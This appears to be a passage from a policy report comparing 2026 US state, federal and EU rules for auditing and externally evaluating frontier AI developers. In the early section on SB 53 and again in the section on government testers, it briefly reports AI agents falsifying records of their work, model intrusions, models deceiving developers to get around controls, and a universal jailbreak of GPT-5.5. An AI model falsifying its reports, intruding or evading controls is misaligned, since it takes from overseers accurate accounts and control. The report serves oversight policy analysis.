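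New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. Two important differences remain. New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It also gives its Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers will share the cost of administering the disclosure rules.

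A short deadline matters only if the law covers the incident. California's SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and as far as anyone knows, the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 injured nobody. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents, some of which falsified records of their work, might fit that description, but the three intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July probably do not. The law might therefore have let Anthropic keep quiet about those three intrusions, which Freedman and Hadfield cite in their case for mandatory oversight.

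### The Illinois audits

Illinois became the third state with an AI safety law and the first to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law, SB 315, passed the state senate by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire a third party every year to check its compliance with the law's main safety section, which includes following its own framework. If a company promised to test every model for help with biological weapons, the auditor should report any test it skipped, but could still find full compliance if the company ran every test with a danger threshold set far too high. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail. Such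 an assessment might have exposed the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, which missed conversations with contractors for 11 months.

Under the law, an auditor is independent if neither it nor the developer has a "financial interest" in the other and its pay doesn't depend on the result. The law doesn't define that term. Owning shares would surely count, but a commercial partnership like the one between Anthropic and Accenture might not, nor might an auditor's hope of being hired again. The report must list any conflicts of interest among the auditor's staff, but the law has no cooling-off period and no limit on how many years an auditor can serve the same company. Plants in Gujarat also chose and paid their own auditors, who produced many false reports even though they had to change clients every three years.

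Auditors get "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require them to read these materials on its premises and restrict the notes they take. The law gives auditors no explicit right to interview staff, which Chiodo considers the most important kind of access.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must describe and justify each redaction. State officials are entitled only to the redacted report, so they may struggle to tell whether a company has used these exemptions to hide an unfavourable finding.

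### Outside evaluation in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice offers one way to meet them. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, commits companies that sign to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each model for systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control. Companies can skip this evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already met the code's conditions, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days.

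The code is more specific than Illinois's law about what testers need. It says that, where appropriate, they should see a model's chain of thought and internal activations, and test the version with the fewest safeguards. It treats at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations, but some evaluators have had less than a week.

The EU's requirements for external evaluators are less specific about independence. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the qualifications evaluators need as technical expertise and strict protocols for security and confidentiality. An evaluator could meet both while hoping for a job at the developer, although the word "independent" should presumably rule out the worst conflicts of interest. The developer must explain its choice of evaluator to the EU's AI Office and pass on the evaluator's report as far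 as existing confidentiality agreements allow. A strict non-disclosure agreement could therefore limit what the office learns.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against these developers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. But the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes talks with developers as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve. The Commission also says that most of the relevant developers have signed the code.

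| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations, with revenue over $500 million | Large frontier developers, on similar terms | Same as California | Developers of the most capable models, presumed to be those above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Required check | Developer assesses its own risks | Developer assesses its own risks | Annual outside audit of compliance, from 2028 | Outside evaluation of the model, with exceptions |
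| Who picks the examiner | No outsider required | No outsider required | The developer, which also pays | The developer |
| Main disclosures | Public framework and risk summaries | Public framework and transparency reports | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Detailed report to the AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act |

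A developer with $50 billion in annual turnover could be fined $1.5 billion in the EU, but only $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. A thorough audit may cost more than the Illinois fine. METR and Redwood's study of a single week's events at OpenAI used about $400,000 in computing credits, not counting salaries. A company that cared only about money might skip its first Illinois audit and pay the fine, although it would have to explain itself to customers and investors.

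### Licensed verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses to certify developers. The government decides which outcomes are acceptable, and IVOs compete to find good ways of checking them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares this to an independent crash test rather than an audit of a company's paperwork. Fathom has spent two years promoting the idea, but the distinction is fair, and Illinois's audits mostly examine paperwork.

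States have moved cautiously on independent verification organisations (IVOs). Virginia ordered a study of the IVO model in April 2026. In May, Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs. According to AI Frontiers, certification there would help a company defend itself in court but wouldn't fully protect it from liability. California's SB 813, which failed, would have offered a liability shield to developers that met an accredited body's standards.

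The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. Its prospects are uncertain. When the sponsors released an earlier draft, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

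The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put developers in two tiers. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual audit much like Illinois's, except that the auditor could also talk to staff and examine systems. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed IVO. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework, and the IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, including for models used only internally.

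The bill improves on Illinois's law in several ways.

- Each IVO would report at least every six months, and send its report to the government and the developer at the same time.
- The report would have to describe any limits on the IVO's access.
- The developer would have 14 days to explain what it would do about the problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough.
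- Officials could read the unredacted report and review redactions they considered too broad.
- An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend use of the model.

The duty to respond is especially valuable because the Belfer Center study found so few public responses. The bill would also count any loss of control as a reportable incident, even if nobody was hurt.

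The bill does not settle how independent an IVO must be. Before licensing one, a Commerce Department official would have to find that it had "demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". Read strictly, that phrase could exclude any body funded by developers' fees, but the bill has developers hire the IVOs, so the department would have to allow some dependence. It would have 180 days to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding. The department could revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to be too dangerous. Otherwise, the IVO would risk little, because injured people could sue it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury.

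The bill's safety standard also seems too permissive, because a developer would pass if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that killed a million people. The expected toll would be 1,000 deaths, so a forecast that the model's medical discoveries would save 2,000 lives might be enough to pass. Developers tend to be optimistic about such discoveries, and an IVO that wanted to keep its client could accept their forecasts.

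### What the developers propose

Anthropic said in a June 2026 policy framework that self-assessment was insufficient. According to Fathom, the framework called for licensing evaluators, pooling their funding, and adding safeguards against developers shopping for lenient ones. It also proposed letting the government block or deter the release of a model that outsiders found unacceptably risky. OpenAI's proposal that month would have let developers hire their own auditors and given the government only an advisory role in releases.

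The House draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have let attorneys general ask a court to stop a dangerous release, but would not have let the government block one on its own. Fathom considers OpenAI's proposal the weakest at separating developers from auditors, because developers would hire auditors that needed no government licence. OpenAI would have CAISI set only the audit method, whereas Anthropic and the House draft would have it decide which outcomes are safe enough.

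Under OpenAI's proposal, evaluators wouldn't need a licence, so new ones could start work sooner. METR and Apollo built their reputations without one. But with licensing, a government could revoke the licence of an evaluator that passes dangerous models. Without it, a lenient evaluator that developers liked could stay in business for years.

### Government testers

AISI and CAISI test models for the British and US governments. Taxpayers fund them, so they don't need developers' fees. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter praised AISI's recruitment. AISI sends headhunters to California and pays far more than government departments usually do, which has attracted people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The same experts urged the EU to expand its own AI safety unit to 100 staff and hire in a similar way.

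AISI is limited by having no law to enforce. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeated the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not properly test the final version, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out, and OpenAI released the model anyway. The safeguards may well have worked. Transformer objects that a company can cite a government test in its favour without having to wait for the results on the final version.

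When testing is voluntary, developers can also decide how much a tester sees, so government testers have the same reason as private ones to stay on good terms with them. Government testers also face political pressure. Transformer cited a report that the US Commerce Department had picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI, then reversed the decision while he was joining.

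AI testing in the United States is now less voluntary than it looks. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government early access to leading models. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Such pressure can give testers access to models, but developers and the public can't learn from it what result a model needs to pass.

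### Arguments against mandatory audits

The most obvious objection to requiring audits is their cost, because a small company pays nearly as much for an audit as a large one. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company that earned $500 million, but 0.01% of the revenue of one that earned $50 billion. The laws mainly address this by exempting smaller companies. The EU code has no revenue floor, but it lets small and medium-sized companies submit less detailed reports. Thresholds based on computing power are less reliable. The experts who drafted the EU chapter assumed that it would apply to 5 to 15 developers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold.

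The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry object to what they consider an "aggressive auditing regime" in the earlier House draft. Developers can reasonably complain that frequent reports take safety staff away from safety work. The reports may also become box-ticking, as the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX did in part. Fathom's answer is to have IVOs test the models directly, using their own methods. That would help, but it would cost more than reviewing documents, so lawmakers can't fully satisfy both objections.

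Others argue that the science is too unsettled for a law to define a good audit. METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate this. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, so that methods can change as the science develops. This is a good way to handle changing methods, but flexible standards are riskier when the developer picks the verifier, because the developer can look for one whose methods suit its model. Assigning verifiers, or having a second one repeat some of the work, would reduce this risk.

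The shortage of auditors may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. Freedman and Hadfield reply that METR, Apollo, SecureBio, security firms and the big audit firms already have much of the expertise but lack a system that requires and rewards their work. Guaranteed demand would probably draw more people into the field, but an accounting firm can't learn to audit a training run in a few months.

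Lawmakers have mostly dealt with the shortage of evaluators by delaying the requirements. Illinois's audits start 18 months after the governor signed the law, and the FRONTIER Act's IVO requirement would begin at least a year after the first IVO with room for a client is licensed. The EU code instead excuses a developer that searches for evaluators and finds none. This prevents a shortage the developer didn't cause from blocking a release, but it also gives developers less reason to help train or pay for more evaluators.
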